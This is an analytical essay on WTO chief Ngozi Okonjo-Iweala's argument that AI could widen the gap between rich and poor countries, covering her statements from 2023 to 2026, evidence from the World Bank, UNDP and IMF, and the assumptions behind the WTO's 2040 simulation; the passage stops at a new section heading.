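# Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala's argument that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries

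## What Okonjo-Iweala claims, and how her view developed from 2023 to 2026

Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala is a Nigerian economist and the Director-General of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva body where 166 members negotiate international trade rules. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) can raise incomes in both rich and poor countries, but that rich countries will pull further ahead unless poorer ones get the electricity, internet connections, skills and technology to use it. WTO economists produced the figures she cites.

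Okonjo-Iweala took office as head of the WTO on 1 March 2021, according to *Ms. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala*, a speaker's biography from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency. Before that, she served twice as Nigeria's finance minister and chaired Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries. She is the first woman and the first African to lead the WTO, according to Africa CEO Forum's *Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala*.

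Okonjo-Iweala has little power to act on her argument herself, because only member governments can make or change WTO rules. In *A Conversation with WTO Director General Dr. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala* (2026), an April interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, she explained that members make decisions by consensus and in practice treat consensus as unanimity. She gave the example of a ministerial conference in Yaoundé a few weeks earlier, where 164 of the 166 members found common ground on a 28-year-old agreement not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as e-books. The other two held out, so the deal failed. A package of WTO reforms stalled with it, because members can tie one item to another.

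Okonjo-Iweala runs the WTO Secretariat, whose staff do research and advise members. She can assign its economists to a question, create new units within it and take its findings to ministers, but she cannot commit any government to act. The Secretariat's main publication on AI and inequality, the *World Trade Report 2025* (2025), likewise carries a disclaimer that its contents are the staff's responsibility and do not necessarily reflect members' positions.

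The WTO's staff also keep to trade. Robert Staiger, its chief economist, told 陈 (2026), in *独家专访WTO首席经济学家*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the WTO does not judge whether a technology is dangerous, and that it deals with AI where it affects intellectual property, technical standards, or trade in goods and services. Okonjo-Iweala's warning stays within that scope, since it concerns who gains from AI and does not address whether AI is safe.

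### The claim and its condition

Her fullest statement is her foreword to the 2025 report. She writes that whether AI helps poorer countries' incomes catch up with those of richer ones (convergence) or widens the gap (divergence) "will depend on the choices we make today".

The claim that the outcome depends on people's choices is hard to get wrong, because that is true of almost any outcome. Her view of what happens if governments do little is more specific. She writes that access to AI and the capacity to take part in digital trade are still "highly uneven", and that without active policy and more international cooperation AI "could deepen inequalities rather than reducing them". So she thinks the gap will tend to widen without such action, although by writing "could" she stops short of a firm prediction.

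Okonjo-Iweala argues that poor countries could gain less from AI than rich ones, but she does not predict that AI will make them poorer. In the staff projections she cites, lower-income economies gain 8 per cent in income by 2040 even if they fail to catch up technologically, compared with 14 per cent for high-income economies. If the lower-income economies partly catch up, their gain reaches 15 per cent.

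Her argument involves two gaps between countries. The digital divide is the difference in internet access, connection speed, cost, devices and digital skills. The AI divide is the difference in the ability to build, run and use AI, which also takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A country can close much of the digital divide and still face the AI divide, because cheap phones and a good connection let people use a foreign chatbot but do not provide the chips or engineers to build one.

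Her reasoning about AI very closely resembles what she says about trade in general. She told CSIS that trade is a means to an end, and that countries need growth to develop. But an economy can grow by 10 or 15 per cent while only a few of its citizens benefit, so governments need other tools to spread the gains.

### Digital trade first

There are few recorded comments on AI from Okonjo-Iweala in 2023, but she was clearly interested that year in digital trade and in who was missing from it. At Davos in January 2023, she said that the future of trade lay in services and had to be green, digital and inclusive, according to Business Standard's *Future of trade is digital, green and inclusive, says WTO Director-General*.

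Later that year, WTO members held a workshop on e-commerce with the digital divide on its agenda. Okonjo-Iweala pointed there to the dramatic growth of services sold across borders over digital networks, according to *E-commerce has emerged as major force in global economic output, trade*, from eTrade for all, a partnership of international bodies that supports e-commerce in developing countries. A WTO speech text on the same topics lists the obstacles countries face: poor connectivity, outdated infrastructure, inadequate digital financial services, and weak digital skills and legal frameworks.

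In February 2024 she made the point about Africa, telling a panel in Abu Dhabi that digital trade was growing by 8 per cent a year, yet Africa had only about 1 per cent of the trade in digitally delivered services. "We need to bridge the digital divide," she said (Nair, 2024, *The future of trade is digital, says WTO's director general*). She also called the small share an opportunity and said Morocco, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria were doing well.

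This shows where her later argument came from, though not when she first came to see AI as a source of inequality. She was already describing a fast-growing market, Africa's small share of it and the missing connections, and she already tended to treat a small share as room to grow.

### AI moves to the centre, November 2024 to January 2025

In November 2024 the WTO Secretariat published *Trading with Intelligence*, its first study devoted to AI and trade. Okonjo-Iweala wrote in the foreword that AI could "reduce trade costs, enhance productivity across sectors, and reshape traditional trade patterns". Kanth (2024) criticized this passage in *DG touts AI's benefits for global trade, despite failures on core issues*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. Okonjo-Iweala was seeking a second term at the time, and Kanth's complaint was that she was promoting a fashionable technology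 while the WTO's main negotiations went nowhere. A critic with that complaint will naturally quote the hopeful lines, so they are a poor guide to the foreword's overall balance.

The study also covered risks. According to eTrade for all's *New report examines how artificial intelligence may shape future of international trade*, the Secretariat noted that governments are regulating AI in increasingly different ways, which may particularly hamper small businesses' trade. It also expected AI to change countries' comparative advantages, the things each can produce relatively cheaply. That matters for her argument because a poor country's role in world trade often depends on one such advantage.

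The launch coincided with the WTO's first conference on AI and trade, where officials, academics and companies discussed services, customs, agriculture, intellectual property and trustworthy AI. Okonjo-Iweala opened the conference by stressing that AI would profoundly affect society and the economy, according to eTrade for all's *WTO Secretariat hosts first conference on interplay between AI and global trade*.

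At Davos soon afterwards, apparently in January 2025, she singled out lower trade costs as a benefit AI could bring to developing countries, as reported in GZERO Media's *AI can reduce trade costs, says WTO's Ngozi Okonojo-Iweala*. Trade costs are what a firm pays, beyond the cost of production, to get a product to a foreign buyer, such as freight and paperwork. They are a heavy burden for countries that are poorly connected to world markets, so a technology that manages logistics and simplifies compliance with foreign rules could help those countries take part in trade. She cited simulations in which world trade grows by about 14 per cent by 2040, then added the condition that adoption has to happen across the board.

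Eight months later, she gave a figure of nearly 40 per cent in her foreword, also for trade and for the same year. The estimate had almost tripled while her argument had barely changed, which is a good reason to assess the argument separately from the numbers.

### The lesson of globalisation, September 2025

The World Trade Report 2025 came out on 17 September, the opening day of the WTO's Public Forum. Okonjo-Iweala presented AI as a bright spot amid the worst disruption to world trade in eighty years. In the foreword, she wrote that AI could lower trade costs, raise productivity and create new kinds of services for countries to export. She also addressed the fear that it could leave behind "many workers, and even entire economies".

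Okonjo-Iweala uses the recent history of globalisation to explain why this should worry everyone. Globalisation brought large gains to rich and poor countries, she writes, but many people and regions did not get an adequate share. She traces much of today's tension over trade to their exclusion, and warns that the world "cannot afford to repeat" it with AI.

The analogy gives governments in rich countries a reason to care. If exclusion turned voters against trade, exclusion from AI could do similar damage, and that damage would spread beyond the places that missed out. At Davos she had presented AI mainly as a chance for developing countries to join world markets, but here she warned of political consequences if they were left out.

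She was more specific at the launch, where she said, in remarks carried by eTrade for all, that people have turned against trade largely because of three or four decades of too little spending on schooling, retraining and help for those who lose their jobs. This blames governments rather than trade. The diagnosis is convenient for the head of a trade organisation, since it lets her admit that globalisation had losers without giving up on open markets, though it may still be right. Anyone who thinks the trade rules themselves held poorer countries back will draw a different lesson for AI, and will want to know who writes the rules and who owns the technology as well as how much governments spend on training.

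A second difficulty is that the analogy does not separate two kinds of loser. Some are workers or regions that lose out inside a country that is doing well, and others are whole countries that never got far into the market. Okonjo-Iweala recognises both. In the CSIS interview she mentioned parts of rich countries that had lost jobs without compensation, and also Africa, which has less than 3 per cent of world trade. Retraining and safety nets are a natural answer for displaced workers in a country that can pay for them, but they do much less for a country whose firms lack reliable power. The history of globalisation therefore supports her general warning better than it supports any particular remedy for the gap between countries.

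Okonjo-Iweala also writes in the foreword that trade can help to spread AI if governments close digital divides, invest in workers and bring their regulations closer together. She reports that she has set up a Digital Trade and Frontier Technologies Hub within the Secretariat to follow developments and support members, a step that did not need the approval of the 166 member governments.

### Opportunity to the fore in 2026

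On 2 April 2026 she spoke by video to African finance and planning ministers in Tangier, at a conference of the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The automatic transcript, United Nations' *Opening of the ministerial segment* (2026), is rough, but her main points are clear. She told the ministers that AI is here to stay and that Africa can work hard to "seize a good part of the market". She said young Africans were already doing well in this field without much help from governments. She still considered it essential to close the digital divide, but said satellite internet now let African countries compete better than if they had to wait for cables.

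She also made a point there about tariffs that is relevant to AI. She said new American tariffs had done Africa little damage overall, but she took little comfort from that. The damage was small because the continent trades so little with the United States and the world, and the same isolation had slowed its growth. A country with little access to AI similarly avoids some of the disruption but misses the income.

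Two weeks later, at CSIS, she spoke of AI almost entirely as good news. World trade in goods had grown by 4.6 per cent in 2025, and trade in AI goods accounted for 42 per cent of that growth. She listed AI with services, digital delivery and green goods as the exciting parts of trade, and said the WTO needed reform to seize opportunities for poorer countries as well as rich ones. She did not warn that AI might widen the gap. Her longest passage on these opportunities answered a closing question about what gave her hope, which explains some of the tone. She still attached her condition in that answer, saying that Africa's digitally delivered exports, which were growing by 15 per cent a year from a share of 0.9 per cent, offered an opportunity "if we can solve some of our digital connectivity issues".

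In the interview, Okonjo-Iweala puts more of the burden on developing countries themselves than she did in the 2025 foreword, which gave international cooperation a larger part. "Don't be looking for aid," she advised African countries, because the world had changed; they should trade more with each other. She also said that developing countries at the WTO should ask whether an agreement will drive growth at home, and not only what technical assistance comes with it. The two positions are compatible, but the difference would matter to a finance minister with a small budget.

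By September 2026, others were including the condition when they introduced the subject. The WTO hosted a World Trade and Tech Day on 14 September, and eTrade for all's announcement, *AI and Trade*, lists a welcoming address by Okonjo-Iweala and a panel on developing economies' place in the AI value chain. *AI and Trade* calls the gains from AI "far from guaranteed" and names uneven adoption and unequal distribution among the obstacles. Those are the organisers' words and don't show what she told the audience.

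The next day the WTO published its 2026 report, on reform of the trading system. Staiger told 陈 that the previous year's report had found that AI's benefits would not spread without a great deal of complementary investment, and that attention had now returned to the system itself. Okonjo-Iweala also emphasized the trading system in October, when she warned of its weakness. She credited a surge in AI-related commerce with helping trade withstand tariffs and war, according to IANS's *Global trade defies tariff shocks, says WTO chief* (2026).

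### A change of emphasis, and a phrase she does not use

When Okonjo-Iweala writes about AI and inequality, she prefers to group countries by income. She does not use the phrase "North–South divide" in either the 2025 foreword or the CSIS interview. The Global North and Global South are loose names for the richer industrialised countries and the poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones. Her CSIS interviewer brought up the Global South, while Okonjo-Iweala herself talked of "south-south trade", meaning trade among developing countries, which by her figures rose from 10 per cent of world trade in 1995 to 25 per cent. Income groups suit this subject better because a North–South division would usually put China, which builds some of the world's leading AI models, in the same group as much poorer countries such as Chad.

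Her view changed mostly in emphasis and detail. By February 2024 she held that poorer countries must close a digital gap before they can share in the gains, and by Davos in 2025 she was applying this idea to AI. She did not withdraw it in her upbeat remarks of 2026, which she made first to ministers she wanted to act and then to an interviewer who had asked for reasons for hope.

One change in her view goes beyond emphasis. In her 2024 Abu Dhabi remarks, Okonjo-Iweala described countries on the wrong side of the digital divide as missing an opportunity. In the 2025 foreword, she argued that AI itself may widen the gap between countries, even while all of them grow richer. This claim is stronger, and it needs an explanation of why AI would favour countries that are already ahead.

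## How AI could widen the gap between countries

Economists at the WTO offer three reasons why AI might favour countries that are already ahead. Firms in richer countries use AI more, so their productivity should rise faster. AI can do some of the work that poorer countries have won by offering low wages. And a few countries have most of the chips, leading AI companies and subsidies. There is good evidence on who uses AI and who trades in the hardware, but very little yet on how much export business poorer countries have lost.

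### Richer countries use AI more

Almost everyone in high-income economies has internet access, compared with about one person in five in low-income economies, according to *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, an article by WTO economists Bacchetta, Bekkers and two colleagues. Connections in poorer countries are also often slower and more expensive. AI adds to richer countries' advantage because it raises the output of the people and firms that use it.

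The WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, surveyed firms for the 2025 report. Of the small firms, 41 per cent reported using AI, compared with over 60 per cent of large ones. In low-income and lower-middle-income economies, fewer than a third of firms used it. Nearly 90 per cent of the firms that used AI reported benefits in their trading activities, though they were judging their own results, and well-run firms may be quicker to adopt AI.

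The difference between small and large firms also separates richer countries from poorer ones, where most people work in tiny businesses. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 per cent of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

The World Bank also reports that by April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. These are shares of people who are already online, so a lack of internet access cannot explain the gap. The figures leave out other chatbots, which matters most for China, where people mainly use Chinese models.

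Newer data on firms look much better for developing countries. In a 2026 survey, the World Bank found that about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But none of those six is a low-income country. The survey also covered only formal businesses with at least five employees, so it left out most of the tiny businesses where people in poorer countries work.

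Totals can also make AI use look more even than it is. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) counts 1.2 billion AI users, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries, in *The Next Great Divergence*, its summary of a December 2025 report. That is unsurprising, since most of the world's people live in developing countries. The share of people who use AI matters more for productivity than the number. In some high-income economies two people in three use AI tools, while in many low-income countries the share is close to 5 per cent.

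How much people use a technology matters, as well as how soon it reaches them. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation of the UNDP report by the agency's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, takes this distinction from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who separated the delay before a technology reaches a country from how much people there use it afterwards. The delay has been very short for AI. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to spread to lower-income countries and the internet about 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The ChatGPT figures for 2025 suggest that the remaining gap is in how much people use AI.

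Even equal use of AI would not guarantee equal gains. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small business owners on stock, customers and marketing, but the World Bank reports that it helped only owners whose businesses were already doing well. Those owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. In China, too, the most productive firms gained most from AI.

If adoption and the mix of jobs stay as they are, the World Bank expects AI's productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of that difference to wider adoption in advanced economies. This supports Okonjo-Iweala's emphasis on policy, because governments can do more about adoption than about the kinds of jobs their citizens have.

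In the most optimistic scenario the World Bank cites, AI would slow the average developing country's catch-up with advanced economies but not reverse it. AI lifts potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Their lead in growth of income per person would be smaller still, because their populations are also growing faster. The poorest countries, which use AI least, could fall further behind.

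### AI competes with cheap labour

Many poor countries have entered world markets by offering low wages, first in factories and more recently in offices. India and the Philippines built large industries around call centres, data processing and back-office work for foreign companies. Companies choosing between workers in Manila and Ohio can now also compare their wages with the price of using AI software for the work.

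The WTO says transcription, translation and support work are increasingly easy to automate. It also expects AI to make production depend more on capital and data, which would hurt countries that compete on low-skilled labour. Manufacturing in these countries may later suffer too. The World Bank warns that low wages will attract less manufacturing as robots become able to do complex tasks. Companies that save on outsourcing would benefit, as would their customers and the firms that sell the software.

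The evidence that this is already happening is thin. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 per cent in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. The World Bank cites this figure, but it also cites studies that find no measurable effect and others that suggest AI could increase outsourcing by making workers in developing countries more productive. The platform's bookings could also have fallen because clients moved elsewhere.

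World exports of digitally delivered services rose by 10 per cent in 2025 to US$5.26 trillion, and Asia's rose by 12 per cent, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (March 2026). But the category includes banking, software and consulting, so the total could easily hide a sharp fall in transcription work.

Estimates of the jobs at risk seem at first to contradict this part of the argument. The World Bank estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could automate about 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, but 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. Early evidence also suggests that ChatGPT has reduced demand for easily automated work much more in rich countries.

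But the estimates cover only existing jobs, and a poor country also loses if AI does work that would otherwise have moved there. The jobs at risk matter beyond their number because they supply a growing share of middle-class employment. In India, employers have already posted fewer vacancies in the white-collar occupations most exposed to automation, with the largest drop in entry-level posts.

Losing a job also does more harm where the government cannot help. Schellekens calls this the vulnerability gap. High-income countries can pay to retrain people, while Viet Nam and the Philippines face job losses in vulnerable industries without much money to spare. Bacchetta and colleagues write that poorer economies struggle to offer displaced workers even minimal help. A country with fewer jobs at risk could therefore still suffer more from each one it loses.

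AI also creates some work that poorer countries can do, such as collecting and labelling the data used to train models. The WTO counts this work as a way into the AI industry but says that fair pay and adequate labour protection remain a challenge. Such work may be a poor replacement for a call-centre industry. The claim that AI weakens the advantage of cheap labour is plausible, but the data cannot yet confirm it.

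### A few countries own the industry

The World Bank lists 17 leading publicly traded AI-related companies as of the end of 2025. Eleven are based in the United States, and the rest are in China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to spend more than US$750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual GDP. According to the WTO, North America received 76 per cent of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025, while each region outside North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East received less than half a per cent.

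Success of this kind tends to reinforce itself. Skilled people attract companies and investors, who fund more research and attract more skilled people, so latecomers find it harder to catch up. Government subsidies add to this effect. The WTO found that high-income and upper-middle-income economies account for over 98 per cent of subsidy measures for AI-related products, although that figure counts measures, not money, and the upper-middle-income group includes China. Subsidies can help poor countries as buyers if they make chips cheaper, but they still make it very hard for a poor country to build its own industry.

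The WTO classes the raw materials, semiconductors, equipment and other inputs on which AI depends as "AI-enabling goods". It valued trade in these goods at US$2.3 trillion in 2023 and US$4.18 trillion in 2025. This trade accounted for the 42 per cent of growth that Okonjo-Iweala cited at CSIS, though it made up only about a sixth of world goods trade.

Those two totals exaggerate the increase, because they don't seem to measure the same thing. The WTO put the 2024 total at US$3.43 trillion. Staiger, its chief economist, said that this trade grew by 16 per cent in 2024 (Keaten, 2026, *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%*). That implies a 2023 total of about US$3 trillion. The WTO has also raised its growth estimate for 2025, from 21.9 per cent in March to 31 per cent in October. The true increase over the two years was therefore probably between 40 and 50 per cent, rather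 than the 80 per cent suggested by the published totals.

The boom was still huge, and it has sped up. In the first half of 2026, trade in these goods was 67 per cent higher than a year earlier and accounted for 47 per cent of the growth in world goods trade, according to Keaten. Staiger said the WTO's forecasters had expected the market to become saturated and were surprised when it didn't.

Asia had 62 per cent of the trade in AI-enabling goods in 2025 and North America had 16 per cent. Asia makes most of the semiconductors and electronics, while North America was buying equipment for data centres. American imports of AI-enabling goods rose by 38 per cent. Africa, South America and the Middle East contributed so little to the growth in this trade that the WTO left them off its chart.

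Some developing countries are among the winners, though. Developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of products for building AI systems, according to the World Bank. The largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, in that order. Some have used this position to move into more advanced work. Malaysia got its first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025, after decades of assembling and manufacturing chips for others. But the World Bank adds that only a few firms are capturing the value in the AI industry, so large exports do not necessarily mean large profits.

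The UN's least-developed countries increased their goods exports by 11 per cent in 2025, compared with 7 per cent worldwide, but this had little to do with AI. The WTO lists coffee, tea, rubber, cocoa, gold and ores as the products that grew most, though some of those ores may end up in electronics. The least-developed countries still accounted for only 1.21 per cent of world goods exports. AI hardware has so far widened the gap between these countries and manufacturing economies such as Viet Nam at least as clearly as the gap between poor countries and rich ones.

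### Whether cheaper and open models change this

Few countries can afford to build a leading AI model, but many more can use one. The World Bank notes that the cost of using advanced language models has fallen considerably, and that many companies offer open-weight models, such as Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and adapt. It even sees an advantage in this concentration, since poorer countries can adapt models that others have spent billions on.

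Small, cheap tools can work well in poor countries. The World Bank describes Nuru, an app that runs on a phone without an internet connection and beat agricultural advisers at diagnosing diseased leaves. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about five dollars per pupil.

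Open models considerably weaken the claim that countries without their own AI industry cannot benefit from AI. They also make these countries less dependent on foreign companies, because a company cannot easily take back a model that someone has already downloaded. But the owners of chips and data centres still earn money when people run open models, so profits remain concentrated. Open models may also become scarcer, since the World Bank found that their share of notable new releases has fallen steadily since 2020.

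Cheaper models make AI more affordable for a clinic in Kenya, but they also make it a stronger competitor to a call centre in Manila. As prices fall, a country's prospects depend less on who owns the best model and more on whether its workers can use AI before losing customers to it.

### The UNDP, the IMF and the World Bank

The UNDP also warns that AI could reverse a long narrowing of inequality between countries unless governments act (*AI risks sparking a new era of divergence*, 2025). Its report takes its title from the Great Divergence, the period after the Industrial Revolution when some regions grew rich and left others behind. The report focuses on Asia and the Pacific, and considers health, education and government as well as income. Schellekens goes a little further than Okonjo-Iweala, who says that AI could widen the gap. He accepts that AI may help poorer countries leap ahead,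 but thinks the forces pulling countries apart are likely to dominate.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave its warning in October 2026. *AI boom fuelling global growth but widening economic divide, IMF warns* (Patel, 2026) reports that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said the AI boom was increasingly shaping countries' economic fortunes. Patel describes the benefits as already concentrating in a small group. The trade figures support this description of the investment boom, but they do not show who will gain once firms everywhere have had time to use the technology.

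The World Bank seems at first to disagree. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it." AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income ones. The share of jobs it could put at risk in developing economies is less than a third of the share in high-income ones.

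Yet the same statement warns that AI could widen gaps between countries without deliberate action. Gill compares a developing country that uses AI with the same country without it, while the UNDP compares it with richer countries. Both can be right, which is consistent with Okonjo-Iweala's argument. The two institutions also agree that AI needs more than the technology itself. Michael Muthukrishna, whom LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025) names as the UNDP report's principal author, argued at the report's launch that giving every child a laptop would achieve little without trained teachers and local lessons. The World Bank makes much the same point about electricity, skills and local data.

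The World Bank and Kanni Wignaraja, who heads UNDP's work in Asia and the Pacific, disagree about how far history is a guide. The World Bank sees AI's rapid spread as a major opportunity for developing countries to catch up. Wignaraja said that "we can't rely on the same triggers or the same pace of catch-up", according to UNDP's *Experts call for people-first AI strategies* (2025). The evidence on use supports Wignaraja's view for now, because although AI reached poorer countries very quickly, people there still use it much less than people in rich countries.

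Gill and Schellekens also disagree about computing power. Gill said that developing countries do not need large models or big data centres to benefit from AI. Schellekens said that countries must invest in computing power, along with skills and sound governance, or risk being left far behind. They differ less on the poorest countries, where Schellekens recommends starting with electricity, internet connections, devices and AI tools that work offline, and Gill also favours small, low-cost tools. The disagreement matters most for middle-income countries, which could afford some data centres but would then have less to spend on helping small firms use AI.

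## The WTO simulation behind her numbers

The gains of 8, 14 and 15 per cent that Okonjo-Iweala quotes come from a computer simulation of the world economy up to 2040. WTO economists ran it for the 2025 report, and *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

A gain of 8 per cent means that low-income economies would produce 8 per cent more in 2040 than they would have without AI, not that they would grow by 8 per cent. Spread over 15 years, that gain adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, and a gain of 14 per cent adds just under 0.9 points. Okonjo-Iweala calls these gains in income, but the economists measured real GDP, which includes profits that go to foreign owners.

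### What the economists assumed

The WTO started with an estimate for the United States by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. They calculated in 2024 that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The WTO used their median, 0.68 points, which compounds to about 11 per cent over 15 years and accounts for much of the final result.

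The WTO's slide presentation *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* explains how the economists adapted the American estimate to other countries. They varied it by occupation, using an index of how far AI's abilities overlap with those a job requires. Managers and professionals score high on such an index, and manual workers score low. The economists then used International Labour Organization data on who does which jobs in each sector and country, so a country with many office workers got a larger gain than one with many farmers. They also scaled the gain by the quality of each country's digital infrastructure, which they took from an IMF index of AI readiness.

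The WTO also assumed that AI would cut the burden of trade documents by 30 per cent, translation costs by 25.5 per cent and logistics costs by 19.5 per cent. All three figures come from its survey with the International Chamber of Commerce, which asked 158 firms how much they thought AI could save them. Only about 14 of those firms were in sub-Saharan Africa. Among small and medium-sized firms, 37 per cent expected AI to more than halve their communication costs, compared with 11 per cent of large firms.

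The economists also assumed that AI would speed up commercial disputes by 5 per cent and cut fuel use by 5.3 per cent, a figure they took from a case study of route planning at Hyundai. These are reasonable guesses, but about half of the projected growth in trade depends on them.

### How the model works

The economists fed all this into the WTO Global Trade Model, a computable general equilibrium model. Such a model is a large set of equations describing what households buy, what firms in each sector and country need for production, and who trades with whom. Economists change some inputs, and a computer finds the prices and wages at which supply matches demand in every market at once.

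Suppose AI makes accounting cheaper in Ireland. Kenyan firms that buy accounting services save money and can lower their own prices. Kenyan accountants lose foreign clients, some of them take other jobs, and wages in those jobs change too. The simulation calculates these linked effects for all sectors and countries together. A separate productivity estimate for each country would miss them.

The model cannot predict technology. *How will global trade patterns evolve in the long run?* (Bekkers, Corong and colleagues, 2023) projects trade up to 2050 with a model of this kind, using outside projections for the wider economy. Before running the AI simulation, the economists likewise decided how much AI would raise productivity and how far poor countries would catch up.

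For this simulation, the WTO added a sector for AI services, which develops and runs AI models and sells their use to other firms. It needs workers, capital, chips, electricity and data centres. Firms that buy AI services hand over about 3 per cent of the tasks done by low-skilled workers and 7 to 9 per cent of those done by everyone else. The economists assumed that the sector would grow by 26 per cent a year and reach about 2 per cent of total output by 2040.

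### What happens to the gap

The WTO published four scenarios. In technology divergence, poorer economies do not catch up in digital infrastructure or technology. In policy catch-up, they close half of their gap in digital infrastructure, and simpler AI tools spread widely. The other two scenarios each add one change to policy catch-up. In technology catch-up, poorer economies also converge towards the best-performing region's productivity in tasks done with AI. In AI catch-up, lagging economies instead become better at producing AI services.

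The table gives the gain in GDP by 2040. Its last column applies the gains to an example in which, without AI, income per person in a rich country would be 20 times that in a poor country.

| Scenario | Low-income economies | Middle-income economies | High-income economies | Rich-to-poor ratio (20 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology divergence | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 21.1 |
| Policy catch-up | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 20.2 |
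| Technology catch-up | 15.3% | 14.1% | 12.4% | 19.5 |
| AI catch-up | 11.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 20.2 |

Suppose that without AI, income per person in 2040 would be US$40,000 in the rich country and US$2,000 in the poor one. Under technology divergence, the rich country reaches US$45,480 and the poor one US$2,152. Both are richer, but the ratio of their incomes rises from 20 to 21.1. Under policy catch-up it rises only to 20.2, and under technology catch-up it falls to 19.5.

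So the scenarios differ less than they appear to from the percentages. Doubling the poor country's gain would matter to people who live on US$2,000 a year, but even in the best scenario the rich country would still be more than 19 times as rich. The gap in dollars grows in every scenario, because 12 per cent of US$40,000 is far more than 15 per cent of US$2,000.

AI catch-up makes almost no difference, since low-income economies gain 11 per cent with or without it. The WTO explains that countries can import AI services, and that producing them is a small industry compared with the sectors that use them. This supports Gill's view that developing countries can benefit without large models or big data centres. But the test is limited, because the economists raised productivity in AI services only relative to the rest of each country's economy, and the result depends on foreign suppliers being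 willing and allowed to sell.

### What it takes to reach 15 per cent

Summaries of the report tend to omit a step. DevelopmentAid's *Artificial intelligence could transform world trade with right policies, report* reports that low-income economies could gain 15 per cent if they halve their gap in digital infrastructure, "through wider AI adoption". The WTO's press release, *AI to boost trade by nearly 40% by 2040*, and Okonjo-Iweala's foreword use much the same wording.

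In the simulation, low-income economies that halve the infrastructure gap gain 11 per cent. The gain reaches 15 per cent only if their productivity in tasks done with AI also converges towards that of the best-performing region. Describing this condition as wider adoption understates it. A clinic can adopt AI by buying a subscription, but to use it as productively as the world's best clinics, it also needs trained staff, good records and competent managers.

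The WTO is also unclear about how much convergence this requires. It defines the scenario as partial convergence, but when it presents the results, it describes economies as catching up to the technological leader. This matters because the step accounts for 4.3 of the 7.7 points added to low-income economies' gain.

Better infrastructure may not explain all of the other 3.4 points, because the economists also changed the kind of AI that spreads in each scenario. In technology divergence, advanced AI spreads. It automates difficult abilities, such as a physicist's mathematical reasoning, and helps high-skilled workers most. In policy catch-up, basic AI spreads instead, automating simpler abilities, such as a paralegal's deductive reasoning, and helping medium-skilled workers most. Bacchetta and colleagues acknowledge that both changes happen at once, and add that the switch to basic AI slightly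 lowers productivity gains in high-income economies, which depend more on high-skilled workers.

That is why rich countries' gain falls from 13.7 to 12.2 per cent. The difference between rich and poor countries' gains shrinks by 4.9 percentage points in this step, and 1.5 of those points come from rich countries gaining less. None of the four scenarios improves infrastructure alone, so a government cannot use the results to estimate how much it would achieve by laying cables.

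This seriously weakens the policy conclusion, because governments that invest in infrastructure still cannot control whether AI helps physicists more than paralegals. If advanced AI brings the largest gains, poor countries could halve the infrastructure gap and still fall further behind.

### Capital gains more than labour

The economists also projected who would gain within countries. According to the WTO slides, income from capital rises by 17 to 18 per cent, depending on the scenario. Low-skilled workers gain 6 to 7 per cent, while medium-skilled and high-skilled workers gain only about 3 per cent. AI services replace labour and use a lot of capital, so the cost of using capital rises by about 14 per cent relative to the average wage.

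The skill premium, the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled workers' wages, falls by 3 to 4 per cent because AI takes over more of what high-skilled workers do. That would make wages slightly more equal. But wealthy people own most capital, so capital's much larger gain could easily outweigh this effect. The WTO does not seem sure of the result, since it ends the same chapter by saying that AI could increase the skill premium.

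These projections are sensitive to how fast AI grows. When the economists let AI services grow by 38 per cent a year instead of 26, wages and employment fell for medium-skilled and high-skilled workers. They also held the savings rate fixed, which probably exaggerates the gain for capital. If people saved more because returns were higher, there would be more capital and its price would rise less.

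The shift towards capital is smallest in low-income economies, but it could still affect the gap between countries. A foreign company that builds a data centre in Kenya can send the profits home. Kenya's GDP would then rise by more than Kenyans' incomes.

### The 2024 simulation

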